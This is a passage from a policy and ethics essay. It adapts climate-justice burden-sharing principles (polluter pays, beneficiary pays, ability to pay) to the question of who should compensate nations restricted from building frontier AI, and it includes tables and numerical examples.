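Who should pay then depends on why the government acted. Suppose a factory poisons a river and the government closes the fishery, which costs the fishers their income. Most people would say the factory should compensate them. If the government had closed the fishery to protect its own fleet from competition, the government should compensate them. The United States probably has both kinds of motive for its chip controls, since it fears what others might do with advanced AI and also wants to stay ahead of China. BIS may exempt American-owned customers in Malaysia because it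 trusts them to keep track of their chips, but delaying their Malaysian competitors does nothing to reduce the number of frontier developers. The United States alone should pay for that part of the loss.

Governments that restrict frontier AI development also risk being wrong. If frontier AI turns out to have been safe, its builders created no danger, and the governments that stopped others from building it caused the whole loss.

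The three readings overlap for the United States but differ for other countries. The Netherlands, for example, has no frontier developer but restricts sales of the machines that make advanced chips.

| | Charge those building now | Charge those whose earlier work used up the margin | Charge those who impose export controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | pays | pays | pays |
| China | pays | pays | does not pay |
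| Netherlands | does not pay | does not pay | pays |
| A country whose only frontier developer has closed | does not pay | pays | does not pay |

When safety really requires a restriction, it makes most sense to charge the past and present builders of frontier AI. It makes sense to charge the restricting government for any part of the restriction that safety doesn't require. Under a treaty that every member signs freely, no member imposes the restriction on another, so only the builders are left to charge.

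### Polluters who did not know

A standard objection to polluter pays is excusable ignorance, meaning that polluters did not know, and could not have been expected to know, that their conduct was harmful. The philosopher Kingston, in *Climate justice and temporally remote emissions*, describes a person who spits an orange pip off a mountain path and accidentally starts a rockslide. We wouldn't hold that person morally responsible for the damage, and early users of coal seem to be in the same position.

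Philosophers disagree about when emitters lost this excuse. Butt (2016), in *Historical Emissions*, mentions dates from 1840 to 1995, including 1896, when the chemist Svante Arrhenius published on carbonic acid and the temperature of the ground, and 1990, when the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published its first report. The choice matters a lot because, by Kingston's figures from the early 2010s, more than half of all carbon dioxide from fossil fuels was emitted before 1990.

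Some philosophers think ignorance doesn't excuse polluters from paying. Caney cites Henry Shue, who holds that it would be unfair to punish people for harm they couldn't have foreseen, but not unfair to make them pay for it. Caney replies that Shue considers only the interests of those who receive the money. A large bill for something nobody could have known about is hard on the person who has to pay it, whether or not we call it a punishment.

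This dispute matters much less for frontier AI, because the leaders of the companies building it have publicly acknowledged the danger. Weil points out that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all signed the 2023 statement on AI risk. According to Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic puts the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent. A company can hardly claim ignorance of a risk that its own chief executive considers that likely.

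Knowing that a serious danger was possible is enough to deprive AI developers of the excuse of ignorance, even though experts disagree about how likely it is. Friedman cites a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 experts in which the median respondent gave a 5 percent chance of an extinction-level event, and one in ten gave 25 percent or more. Butt quotes Alexa Zellentin, who argues that early industrialists could have been expected to know that they were on a path they did not fully control and whose effects they could not foresee. That describes AI developers much better than early industrialists. In a letter that Weil quotes, Anthropic told California lawmakers that best practices in AI safety were still "the subject of original scientific research".

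The years before 2023 are less clear, but Butt's argument about past emitters helps. He accepts for the sake of argument that they were innocent, then asks whether they would have acted differently if they had known the likely effects. If we are convinced that they would have carried on regardless, their ignorance made no practical difference and should not cancel the debt. Butt wants stronger proof than a balance of probabilities and suggests the standard used in criminal trials.

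For climate change, we can only guess whether past emitters, now dead, would have acted differently had they known the danger. For AI, we can look at what developers did once the warnings were public. Friedman quotes Elon Musk, the head of xAI, saying that he dragged his feet on AI and robots out of fear, then decided that it was happening with or without him, and is now going at full speed. Other developers also went on to train larger models after signing the statement. Earlier knowledge probably would not have stopped them, although it might have led them to spend more on safety.

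Others would avoid questions about knowledge by applying strict liability, under which someone who causes serious harm must pay even if they took reasonable care. Kingston objects that the law usually reserves strict liability for dangerous or unusual activities, whereas everyone burned coal, and that it usually requires advance notice that people will have to pay. Frontier AI development is unusual, since only a few companies do it, and Weil argues that courts should treat it like blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger. The notice requirement is harder to meet, because nobody warned developers that they might have to pay for other nations' restraint, and a treaty could give notice only for future development.

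### Polluters who are gone, poor or unwilling

Kingston roughly estimates that people now dead, and so unable to pay, released about half of the carbon dioxide emitted since 1750. A common reply is that their countries still exist, so Britain can pay for what Britain emitted. Caney rejects this as unfair to people who had no say in those decisions. He imagines two families. Several generations ago, one sent a son to Eton and the other sent a son to an ordinary school. Nobody would think the first family's child today should get a worse education to even things out.

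The companies that built frontier AI still exist, and some of their founders still run them, so they can still be charged. That could change if a halt lasted for decades. By 2060 an American taxpayer might reasonably ask why they should pay for a race that ended before they were born. Payers could avoid this by putting a large sum into a fund early, while the people who made the decisions are still around to contribute.

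Caney thinks poverty only postpones the duty to pay. A very poor country should not have to pay for its pollution, but it should if it later becomes rich, even if the new wealth has nothing to do with the pollution. Few frontier developers could use this excuse, since poor countries can't afford the training runs. But a treaty might itself make the payers poorer. A company that has to stop training new models may lose investors, even if it can keep selling its existing ones.

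Polluters who refuse to pay are a more serious problem for AI than for climate change. The United States would owe a large share on every reading in the table, and no court or coalition could force it to pay. Caney's final position combines principles by passing unpaid shares to the most advantaged people in the world, many of whom are also American.

### When to start counting

The date from which contributions count can change the shares even when everyone agrees on who contributed what. Suppose X carried out 100 units of a dangerous activity before a chosen date and 100 after it, while Y carried out none before and 100 after. X's share is 67 percent (200 of 300 units) if all the activity counts, but 50 percent (100 of 200) if only the later activity does.

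Now suppose that all 300 units together impose losses of $3 billion on restricted nations, or $10 million a unit.

| | X pays | Y pays | Nobody pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything counts | $2 billion | $1 billion | nothing |
| Only later use sets the shares, but X and Y cover the whole loss | $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion | nothing |
| Only later use counts, and X and Y cover only the loss it caused | $1 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |

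In the middle row, Y pays $500 million for something X did. Kingston makes this objection to proposals that would split the whole cost of climate change according to emissions since 1990, because they would charge newly industrialising countries for more than they caused, which goes against the spirit of polluter pays. The bottom row avoids this but leaves a third of the loss with the restricted nations, who did the least to cause it.

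In practice, the start date should matter less for AI than for carbon, because so much of the activity is recent. According to Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, 23 times the $433 million it spent in all of 2023. If other developers have grown at anything like this pace, counting from 2020 or from 2023 would give nearly the same shares. The date could still matter a lot if responsibility is measured by contributions to knowledge, since a few early discoveries may have done more to make frontier AI possible than billions of dollars of later spending.

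### Measuring each contribution

The harm that would justify charging polluters is easier to show for climate change than for AI. The planet has warmed, and scientists can estimate how much warming each tonne of carbon dioxide causes. AI has not caused a catastrophe, and much of the harm that justifies the restrictions has not happened and may never happen. The restricted nation's loss is real, but it results from other people's fear of that harm.

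The risk is also hard to divide among developers, because they affect each other. Suppose that developers A and B would each create one point of yearly risk working alone, but four points together, because each skimps on testing to keep up with the other. If A came first, one could say that A added one point and B added three. B would answer that A's presence caused half the risk. Averaging over both possible orders, a method economists call the Shapley value, gives each of them two points. That seems fair if A and B behave alike, but it is unfair if A tests its models properly and B doesn't, and finding out who tested properly would take inspectors.

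Any workable scheme therefore has to use a stand-in for risk. The most familiar is training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model. Epoch AI, a research group, calls it a useful proxy for what models can do, and the European Union's AI Act uses it to decide which models need closer regulation. *Training Compute Thresholds (2024)* defends this use but presents compute as a first filter, which should prompt closer examination of a model rather than settle how dangerous it is. A charge based on compute would rely on it more heavily, because every extra unit would cost the developer money.

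Charging developers by training compute could badly misjudge what they owe. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, revealed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Outsiders had typically overestimated their compute. Kaplan, who is Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes most of the recent gains to better algorithms. His colleague Sam McCandlish added that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). If that is right, a charge based on compute would undercharge Anthropic for its part in advancing the frontier.

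Suppose two developers build equally capable and equally dangerous models, one using 10^26 operations and the other 3 × 10^25. A charge on compute would make the less efficient developer pay 77 percent of the bill. But the efficient developer has arguably created more danger, because if its methods leak, many more people could afford to copy the result.

Charging by compute also requires deciding whose compute to count and for which uses. Epoch AI estimates that even the best-resourced frontier developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, so a country's total is a poor measure of its part in frontier development. Companies also use their chips to serve customers and to study safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, propose a way of separating work that makes AI more capable from other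 work. They would rather count too much than too little, which makes sense for slowing AI down, but using their approach to set payments would mean charging for safety research.

Inspectors could at least check compute, since it is a physical quantity, though developers usually keep the figures secret for competitive reasons. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a measure of how the company divides its compute. If publishing such figures led to a larger bill, fewer companies would volunteer them.

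Capability is closer to what people fear. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) presents a statistical framework that puts models on a single scale even if they took different tests, without assuming anything about how ability depends on compute. A developer's contribution could then be measured by how far it raised the top of that scale. However, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to automating AI research are getting harder to measure. Kaplan discusses another measure, how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. It leaves out the later stage, in which developers teach models to write code and solve scientific problems. A charge on capability would also treat careful and reckless developers alike.

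Deployment, meaning how widely people use a model, is easy to measure from sales and user numbers. It is a reasonable guide to risks that come from customers, such as fraud or help with weapons, but it misses dangers that arise inside the company, where, Anthropic reports, AI systems increasingly help build their successors. Revenue is also a better measure of who gains from AI than of who makes it dangerous, so a charge on deployment moves away from polluter pays.

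A mixture of these measures would probably be less unfair and harder to game than any one of them. Precision may not matter much for a rough division between countries, because on any of the measures the United States would owe the most, China would come second, and most other countries would owe close to nothing. It would be harder to divide the charge between companies, and to decide whether a developer or its home state should pay.

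### Why liability for harm would not pay for restraint

Legal scholars have proposed ways to make AI developers pay for the harm they cause. Weil explains that American victims generally have to prove that a developer failed to take some established precaution. Courts rarely ask whether it was reasonable to build the system at all, just as they don't ask whether a driver who hit someone needed to make the trip. Weil would make developers strictly liable, so that they pay for harm even when they followed best practice.

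That still leaves disasters too large for any company to pay for, or so large that no courts survive to hear the case. Weil proposes adding punitive damages to ordinary compensation when a small accident shows that a much worse one could easily have happened. He calculates that if there are 1,000 such near misses for every catastrophe, the damages can account for a harm 1,000 times larger than the largest a company could insure against. If there are only ten near misses, developers will have little reason to guard against the worst cases.

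Friedman would instead spread the cost across the industry. When one company causes a catastrophe and can't pay for all of it, the other frontier companies would cover the rest. Each would pay according to how risky it is, using a formula that might include compute, the size of its models and its revenue. American regulators already charge banks for deposit insurance in a similar way. Friedman hopes that companies would then watch each other, since each might have to pay for the others' mistakes.

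These proposals mainly concern claims within one legal system. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) considers harm that crosses borders, using the arrangements for nuclear accidents and vaccine injuries as models. Under the Paris Convention on nuclear liability, a reactor's operator is liable without proof of fault. Victims can claim from at least €700 million in private insurance, then €500 million from the state concerned and €300 million from the member states together. Tran doubts that this arrangement could easily be adapted to AI, because many companies in many countries contribute to one system and their contributions are hard to trace. States with small nuclear industries, or none, have also asked why they should help pay for accidents at larger and riskier plants abroad. Tran does not propose a particular scheme.

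None of these schemes would pay a restricted nation, because they compensate people injured by an AI system and a nation that holds back has suffered no such injury. In Caney's terms, they cover the costs of coping with harm, while the restricted nation bears the cost of giving up a benefit. Weil's punitive damages come closest because they charge for risk itself, but a court could award them only after an accident and only to someone who sued. Weil also accepts that some contributions to AI risk are too indirect for courts to handle. He thinks nobody could plausibly sue a developer merely for spurring its rivals into a careless race. A restricted nation's complaint is even less direct, because the race must first lead to fear of disaster, and that fear to a treaty or a licence rule.

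If the restrictions work and there is never a catastrophe, developers will owe nothing under any of these schemes, while the restricted nation's losses will continue every year. Compensation would therefore need a regular charge that developers owe whether or not an accident happens. Friedman's formula could help to set it, because the total would still have to be divided among companies that each added an uncertain amount to the danger. A developer that paid the charge would remain liable for any harm its systems caused. It would not be paying twice, because the money would go to different people for different losses.

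## Beneficiary pays: charging those who gain

A charge on the builders of frontier AI would fall almost entirely on the United States and China, but people elsewhere also gain from frontier AI. Investors in Norway can own shares in American AI companies, and a Danish hospital can save money by using their models. Under beneficiary pays, such investors and hospitals would help pay to compensate restricted nations, even though they have done nothing wrong.

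### Gains from injustice and gains from harm

Philosophers who defend the principle usually apply it to gains that come from an injustice. Butt, in *On Benefiting from Injustice*, imagines four people who each farm a quarter of an island and need 200 kilos of a root crop a year to live. One works from dawn to dusk and harvests 700 kilos, while the other three do just enough to get by. One of these three secretly tries to divert the underground river towards her own land but makes a mistake. Her crop and one neighbour's fail, and another neighbour's doubles to 400 kilos. The saboteur kills herself, and the neighbour with no crop will starve unless someone gives her 200 kilos.

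The hardest worker has the most to spare, so she should pay under the ability-to-pay principle. Butt finds this objectionable. He thinks the farmer whose crop doubled has a special connection to the victim, because the same act ruined the victim's harvest and doubled hers, and she can hardly claim to have earned the extra 200 kilos.

In *Climatic Justice and the Fair Distribution of Atmospheric Burdens*, Page (2011) applies the same idea to climate change. He sees the injustice as many states taking more than a fair share of the atmosphere's capacity to store greenhouse gases. He compares rich countries today to people who receive the interest on stolen property. These recipients stole nothing, but they are indirectly at fault for as long as they keep the proceeds and do nothing about the damage. Their debt ends when they have put the injustice right or used up the gains.

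A wider version of the principle requires only that the activity was harmful. Richard (2026), in *Who Bears the Climate Burden?*, quotes the political theorist Robert Huseby's definition. Roughly, if you gain from someone else's action and that action harms another person, you owe that person compensation up to the amount of your gain, unless somebody else has a stronger duty to pay. A restricted nation would then have to show only that frontier AI had enriched some people and harmed others, not that anyone had wronged it.

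This version is probably too broad. Richard describes two neighbours, one who grows tropical plants and one who runs a solar energy business. A long spell of cloud and rain makes the plant grower richer and the solar business poorer, but the plant grower doesn't seem to owe any compensation. Human actions often have the same effect. A new bridge may bring customers to one town's shops and take them from another's, and we don't expect the shopkeepers who gain to pay those who lose.

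So a restricted nation has a better claim if it can point to an injustice. It might argue that a few countries have taken all the room for safe development, or that a government has restricted more than safety requires. It need not show that anyone is to blame. Barry and Kirby (2017), in *Skepticism about Beneficiary Pays*, imagine two villages that fish the same river and have always had plenty. The upstream village takes many fish and stores them in the snow, until the downstream village goes hungry and both discover that the stocks were limited. Barry and Kirby think the upstream villagers should hand over some of the stored fish, although they could not have known the stocks were limited. If they had already given the fish to a neighbouring town, the town should hand some over. People who bought shares in AI companies would be in the town's position.

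### Why a gain should create a debt

Barry and Kirby collect several reasons for thinking that innocent people should give up such gains. The philosopher Robert Goodin compares the gains to goods with a tainted title, and the law already makes people return money that reached them by mistake. Butt appeals to sincerity, arguing that we undermine our condemnation of an injustice if we refuse to undo its effects because we profit from them. Barry and David Wiens have also argued that people who keep such gains typically sustain the harm, because keeping them makes it harder to meet the victims' claims.

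The argument about sustaining harm applies well to export controls. American cloud companies in Malaysia have a licence exemption, so a customer may move to one of them this year and still be paying it next year. The company then keeps gaining at its local competitor's expense for as long as the rule lasts. The argument is weaker for the Danish hospital, because its savings don't keep any country out of frontier development.

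Beneficiary pays can also apply to people whose part in a problem is too small to trace. Barry and Kirby cite the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who thinks that individuals don't cause global warming, and point out that many people have nonetheless gained from the emissions. Similarly, no single chatbot subscriber causes a company to train its next model, but each subscriber benefits from it.

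Mintz-Woo reports the objection that people can't choose whether they benefit from past emissions, and that giving up benefits that extend throughout their lives might be too much to ask. This objection is weaker for AI because people choose to buy AI shares and subscriptions, though they may not choose whether their bank or hospital uses AI.

Courts would probably not help collect the money. According to Butt, claims for unjust enrichment are broadly limited to people who freely accepted a benefit or who hold property or money that someone else has a strong claim to. Page finds no plausible legal case for recovering gains from climate change, although he thinks the moral case is powerful. People who gain from AI would also pay only if a treaty or tax required it.

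### Why pay restricted nations rather than anyone in need

Even if someone ought to give up a gain, it doesn't follow that the money should go to the people whose loss produced it. Huseby (2015), in *Should the beneficiaries pay?*, rejects the principle altogether, and Richard sets out an objection that he shares with Carl Knight and other critics. A dying wrongdoer injures one person and thereby enriches a bystander, while a natural disaster leaves someone else just as badly off as the victim. The critics think it would be unfair for the bystander to favour the wrongdoer's victim, because only a chain of causes connects the two of them. Luck egalitarianism, a rival view, holds that the bystander should give up the windfall because it is bad for luck alone to make people unequal, and that anyone who has had bad luck may receive it.

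Barry and Kirby reply with the example of a law firm whose senior members make it systematically harder for women to win promotion. Some men rise as a result, perhaps without knowing why. Barry and Kirby argue that these men owe something to the women at the firm, not just to unlucky people in general. The licence exemption in Malaysia is similar. If the American company owes anything for the customers it gained, it seems to owe it to the competitor that lost them, and could not settle the debt by donating to flood victims in Peru.

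Richard doubts that the point holds generally. When a wrongful act makes one person better off and another worse off, the beneficiary is specially placed to undo the gain, but can do so by giving the money to any victim of wrongdoing. Anyone with enough money can repair the loss. Richard allows an exception where the beneficiary holds the very thing the victim is entitled to. The law firm promotions seem to fit this exception.

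A place at the frontier of AI might fit it too. If the world can tolerate only three frontier developers, and every nation had a fair claim to a chance at a place, then the companies holding those places have something that belonged partly to others. In climate change, the equivalent loss falls on countries that can no longer use their share of the carbon budget. Richard's argument concerns injuries such as extreme weather and lost homelands, so it does not cover that loss.

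Other philosophers are divided on the beneficiary pays principle. Duus-Otterström (2016), in *Benefiting from injustice and the common-source problem*, argues that innocent beneficiaries of an injustice may have an extra reason to help its victims, as part of repairing the wrong. Fornaroli (2025), in *On corrective and distributive requirements*, thinks the principle can be defended only as a matter of how goods should be distributed. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, as summarised in Aarhus University's *New research in the Journal of Political Philosophy*, objects that the best explanations of the duty to pay would also oblige victims to accept the money. It is hard to believe that a restricted nation would do wrong by turning down a payment, perhaps so that it could go on criticising the payer.

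What AI developers owe restricted nations under this principle depends on where their profits come from. Suppose frontier developers earn $60 billion a year in profit, and would earn $50 billion if firms from restricted nations could compete with them. The $10 billion difference comes from the restriction, so restricted nations have a special claim to it. The other $50 billion comes from selling something useful. Governments may have good reasons to tax it, but restricted nations have no better claim to the revenue than other countries do, unless they can show that the developers hold their market positions unfairly. Beneficiaries owe no more than they gained from the restriction, so if restricted nations lost $15 billion, these payments would leave $5 billion of their losses uncovered.

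### Gains from AI and gains from restraint

Restraint itself benefits everyone by lowering the risk of catastrophe. Page (2015), in *Qui bono?*, draws a similar distinction between two reasons rich states could pay poorer ones to keep tropical forests standing. The first, which he calls unjust enrichment, is that rich states' wealth came from activities that warmed the planet. The second, which he calls the policy beneficiary version, is that the forests will protect them. He prefers the first.

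Who pays depends greatly on whether the charge is for gains from AI or gains from restraint. The profits from advanced AI go mainly to the countries that build it, and rich countries are best placed to gain from using it. Restraint benefits everyone whom a catastrophe would have hurt, including people in the restricted nations.

In the earlier example, cutting the yearly chance of a catastrophe by half a percentage point was worth $2.5 billion a year in output to Country A, which has 10 million people. If Country B, which has 50 million, produces $100 billion a year, the same cut is worth $500 million a year to B, which would bear 17 percent of any cost the two countries shared. B's share is much larger if the benefit is measured in lives instead of output. Suppose a catastrophe would kill one in ten people in A, which has good hospitals and large stocks of food, and half of the people in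 B, which has neither. The restrictions would save an average of 5,000 lives a year in A and 125,000 in B, so B would bear 96 percent of the cost.

Sending nearly the whole bill to the most vulnerable country is plainly unfair. Page faces a milder form of this problem with unjust enrichment, since poor countries have also gained something from industrialisation. He answers that no state should have to pay once it could no longer meet its people's basic needs. That would protect B, but a middle-income country that could afford to pay might still owe more than a rich one simply because it was in greater danger.

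Page bases the policy beneficiary version on reciprocity, which also limits who must pay. A state that has freely endorsed a common goal can't refuse to pay its fair share while it benefits and others pay theirs. Members of a treaty on frontier AI would meet that condition. But Thailand never endorsed the American licence rule, and neither did most of the countries that may be safer because of it. For export controls, this version would require payment from few countries beyond the United States and the allies that joined in.

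Armstrong avoids charging the vulnerable in another way. Page counts him as a defender of the policy beneficiary version, but Armstrong applies the principle of fairness so that only those who use up the shared good have to pay. For AI, those are the countries that build frontier systems. Country B would owe nothing for merely being safer. But Norway would owe nothing either, and the payers would be much the same as under polluter pays. Heyward (2021) finds something similar in climate ethics. She concludes that beneficiary pays is superfluous if it only supplements or limits the other two principles, though it might still stand as a principle of its own. To add any payers for AI, beneficiary pays will have to charge people for what they gain from AI itself.

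### Whether the leaders earned their lead

AI companies may answer that they earned their gains because they hired the researchers, took the financial risks and paid for the chips, and that a country that did none of this has no claim on the proceeds. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) reject this view in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, even though Gabriel works for Google DeepMind, a leading developer. They argue that everyone is entitled to benefit materially from advanced technologies, which they define as those that transform many areas of life and could create enormous value.

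One of Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's five arguments bears on whether the leaders earned their lead. Every invention depends on knowledge that earlier generations built up around the world. AI developers also depend on people working now, including teachers, rare earth miners, and the taxpayers who fund universities and power grids. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think that developers who draw on this shared knowledge and work should give something back, and that the people who sustain it should get a fair return.

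Nozick's example of someone who throws books into your house and sends a bill suggests that people owe nothing for benefits that simply arrive. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that AI companies collected knowledge on an industrial scale and used it to make products, as if Nozick's householder had gone out to gather the books and then opened a shop. Another objection is that some people, such as young children and the inhabitants of remote islands, have contributed nothing to AI. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that nobody could measure each person's contribution, so the best practical course is to share the benefits with everyone.

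They don't deny that inventors deserve a reward, and they accept that some people may deserve more than others, but they reject a right to exclusive benefit. Their example is the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London who developed obstetric forceps in the early 1600s and kept them secret for more than three generations, although the instrument could have saved mothers and babies everywhere.

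This is a good answer to a developer that claims to owe nothing, but it doesn't settle who should pay whom. Everyone has the entitlement, including a farmer in Iowa and a farmer in Brazil, whether or not Brazil can buy chips. If larger contributions deserve larger returns, restricted nations with strong universities would have a better claim than poor ones. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh leave open how much people should receive. They would put the duty on technologists, whom they define to include investors and policymakers as well as engineers, but they don't divide the cost among them. They accept that ordinary sales might sometimes be enough if prices don't keep people out, although they doubt markets alone would be enough for advanced AI. A company with a free chatbot could reply that it has already begun to meet this duty.

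Scientists normally give back to the common stock of knowledge by sharing what they discover. Where a technology could do great harm, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that developers may have to withhold knowledge, and they suggest providing the benefits through tools and services instead. It seems to follow that countries that withhold the methods of frontier AI from a restricted nation should give it dependable access to the finished systems.

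### Measuring the gain

Profit is the easiest gain to look up, but a developer can gain a great deal without making a profit. A fast-growing company that spends most of its income on computing may report a loss while its shares become far more valuable. Profit also leaves out what customers gain, and companies can shift profits to low-tax countries.

A country's output, the value of everything it produces, includes the gains of businesses that use AI. But economists would have to estimate what output would have been without AI, and output leaves out much of what people get for free. Counting users is simpler. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh cite a 2025 figure that two billion people lack internet access, so those people can gain from AI only indirectly, if at all. But a count of users gives a student looking for a recipe the same weight as a lawyer who does a week's work in a day.

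Consumer gain is the difference between what people would pay for something and what they do pay. Someone who would pay $100 a month for a tool that costs $20 gains $80. This measure covers free services, but researchers must find out what people would pay, which depends on income. A poor person who relies on a free chatbot for medical advice might be able to pay only a dollar or two for it.

Suppose all the frontier developers are based in Country X and earn $60 billion a year in profit. X has 150 million AI users, A has 5 million, and B has 20 million, mostly on free versions. AI adds $200 billion a year to output in X, $15 billion in A and $1 billion in B. The average user gains $600 a year in X and A, and $40 in B.

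| Share of the bill if countries pay by | Country X (builds AI) | Country A (rich) | Country B (poor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' profit | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Added output | 93% | 7% | less than 1% |
| Number of users | 86% | 3% | 11% |
| Consumer gain | 96% | 3% | 1% |

The builder pays the largest share on every measure, but the poor country's share ranges from zero to 11 percent. Charging by the number of users would be hardest on the poor.

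Page faced the same difficulty with industrialisation, because he could not tell how much wealth came from burning fossil fuel. He suggested using the value of a region's produced assets per person instead, which in 1994 was $62,000 in North America and $4,000 in South Asia. This measure would not work for AI, because countries acquired most of their assets before AI was very useful. A rich country that hardly used AI would pay as much as an equally rich one that used it everywhere.

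Gains also spread. Mintz-Woo points out that the proceeds of oil pass from executives to shareholders, janitors and shopkeepers until nobody can trace them. Page even says that all existing wealth is tainted to some extent. Gains from AI are easier to trace because they are recent and most of the companies still exist. But AI contributes to many other products. If a drug company uses it to help discover a medicine, nobody can say exactly how much of the profit came from AI.

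### Polluter pays, then receives

Charging people for every gain could also discourage useful work. A company that invents a cheap way to keep people cool profits from global warming, but it would have little reason to invent it if it had to hand over those profits. In *What do climate change winners owe, and to whom?*, Mintz-Woo and Leroux (2021) therefore propose charging only for passive gains, which people would get without changing what they do, and not for active gains, which they get by adapting.

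Let *C* be the old conditions and *C′* the new ones, let *a* and *a′* be what a business does in each, and let *π* be its profit. The total gain is then

*π*(*a′*, *C′*) − *π*(*a*, *C*) = [*π*(*a*, *C′*) − *π*(*a*, *C*)] + [*π*(*a′*, *C′*) − *π*(*a*, *C′*)].

The first bracket is the passive gain and the second is the active gain. Suppose a power company earned $100 million a year before anyone built AI data centers nearby. Electricity prices have since risen, so it would now earn $130 million with the same plants. It has also built a new plant, and now earns $150 million in total. Its passive gain is $30 million and its active gain is $20 million.

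Mintz-Woo and Leroux also take the unusual view that passive winners owe their gains to the polluter, as long as the polluter has compensated the people it harmed. If people have to pay for the harm they do to bystanders, they should also be paid for the good they do, since otherwise they will do too little of it. When polluters no longer exist or refuse to pay, passive winners should pay the victims directly, up to the amount they gained. In the case of AI, a developer that had compensated restricted nations could ask the power company for its $30 million. If the developer refused to compensate anyone, the power company would owe the money to those nations.

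Mintz-Woo and Leroux mean their principle to cover any activity that has side effects on others, so a nation that voluntarily gave up frontier AI might try to use it. Other countries passively gain safety from its restraint. The reward could be very large. Suppose Country A had a 5 percent chance of becoming a developer that would add one percentage point to the yearly chance of a disaster, and that the disaster would cost other countries $100 trillion. By holding back, A spares them an expected loss of $50 billion a year, forty times its own expected loss of $1.25 billion.

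There are good reasons to refuse this claim. Mintz-Woo and Leroux assume that the activity is optional, neither a duty nor a wrong. If building another frontier system would endanger the world, A has a duty to hold back, and doing so avoids harm rather than conferring a benefit. The reward would also overlap with polluter pays. If A would have to pay for the risk it added by building, it already has a reason to stop, and paying it to stop would count the same risk twice. Finally, nearly every country refrains from building frontier AI, and each could demand a reward based on whatever chance it claimed to have had of building it.

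Nations under export controls could use the principle differently, because they did not choose to hold back. The United States made that choice for Thailand, for example. If the controls make the world safer, the United States has caused both Thailand's loss and other countries' gain, so it should compensate Thailand first. It could then ask countries that became safer without doing anything, such as Norway, to contribute. If the United States refused to pay, Norway would owe Thailand directly, up to the value of its own gain.

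But Mintz-Woo and Leroux would compensate only those who lose on balance. Country A is a net winner, because it gains twice as much from the extra safety as it loses from the restriction. If the United States had imposed that restriction, A would receive nothing and would owe the United States up to $1.25 billion a year. Under the principle of fairness, A would still have a claim to compensation.

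## Ability to pay: charging those who can best afford it

Under ability to pay, a country's share depends only on what it can afford. Governments already estimate ability to pay when they collect income tax or divide up the United Nations budget. Polluter pays depends on how much each country added to the danger, and beneficiary pays on how much each one gained, both of which are hard to measure for AI.

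Caney (2010) applies the ability-to-pay principle to the climate costs that polluters can't or shouldn't cover in *Climate change and the duties of the advantaged*. These costs come from the emissions of people who have since died, warming that humans didn't cause, and emissions that poor people need in order to live decently. Caney argues that the wealthy should pay all of these costs, and pay more the wealthier they are.

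The builders of frontier AI are alive and rich, so the polluter-pays principle leaves fewer costs uncovered. But some losses may be nobody's fault. A government might restrict frontier AI on the best evidence it has and learn ten years later that the danger was small. Or every country might join a complete halt, so that nobody was using up the margin for safe development. Ability to pay is one way to decide how much each country should give up in these cases.

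### Paying for something that is not your fault

A wealthy person may object that it is unfair to pay for a problem that someone else caused. Caney replies that if the wealthy don't pay, either the poor will have to or the victims of climate change will go without help, and neither group is at fault. Since somebody innocent will bear the cost whatever happens, it should be the people who can pay and still live very comfortably.

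Caney's reply is strongest where no culprit can pay. For most AI losses there is a fourth option, charging the builders, and Norway could fairly ask why it should pay when they have the money. The reply therefore supports charging Norway for losses without a culprit, and perhaps for shares the builders refuse to pay, but not for the whole bill.

Caney also adjusts the principle to account for how people got their wealth. Two people might each be worth $10 million, one from shares in a frontier AI company and the other from making furniture. Both can object that taxes discourage enterprise and restrict their freedom. If the AI company grew rich by taking more than its fair share of the room for safe development, only the furniture maker can add that she got her wealth justly. On Caney's view she should pay less than the shareholder, though he gives no formula for how much less. He would also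 have people pay more if their fortunes came from unrelated injustices, such as slavery.

### Justice or charity

If paying according to ability is a duty of justice, a wealthy state owes a definite amount and does wrong by withholding it, whereas donors to charity decide how much to give and to whom.

Caney thinks we already accept a duty to help people whose troubles we didn't cause. If someone sitting next to you falls seriously ill and you are well placed to help, you should. He also argues that anyone who accepts a duty not to harm people should accept a duty to aid them. Harming people is wrong because it stops them from pursuing their basic interests, and if those interests matter, we have a reason to protect them from other threats too.

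Duus-Otterström objects that the ability-to-pay principle relies on a duty to improve the lives of strangers anywhere in the world (reported in McLaughlin's *Climate Change Burden Sharing*, 2019). Some people deny that we have this duty, and governments that deny it are unlikely to sign an agreement based on it.

One reply does not depend on that duty. In *Global environment and international inequality*, Shue supposes for the sake of argument that rich states have no general obligation to help poor ones. Poor states then have no general obligation to help rich ones either. If you are starving and a neighbour asks you to stop looking for food and mend his leaking roof, without promising you any food, you can reasonably refuse. Shue concludes that people who lack essentials should not bear the costs of even their own cooperation. If rich states ask a poor one to give up frontier AI for everyone's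 safety, they should cover the cost.

This argument fits poor countries that sign a treaty, but countries under export controls haven't been asked for anything they could refuse. Shue's other claim, that everyone has a duty not to hinder other people's efforts to secure a minimum for themselves, is more useful for them. Controls that set back a poor country's growth could violate that duty. Neither argument applies to Country A, because it is rich.

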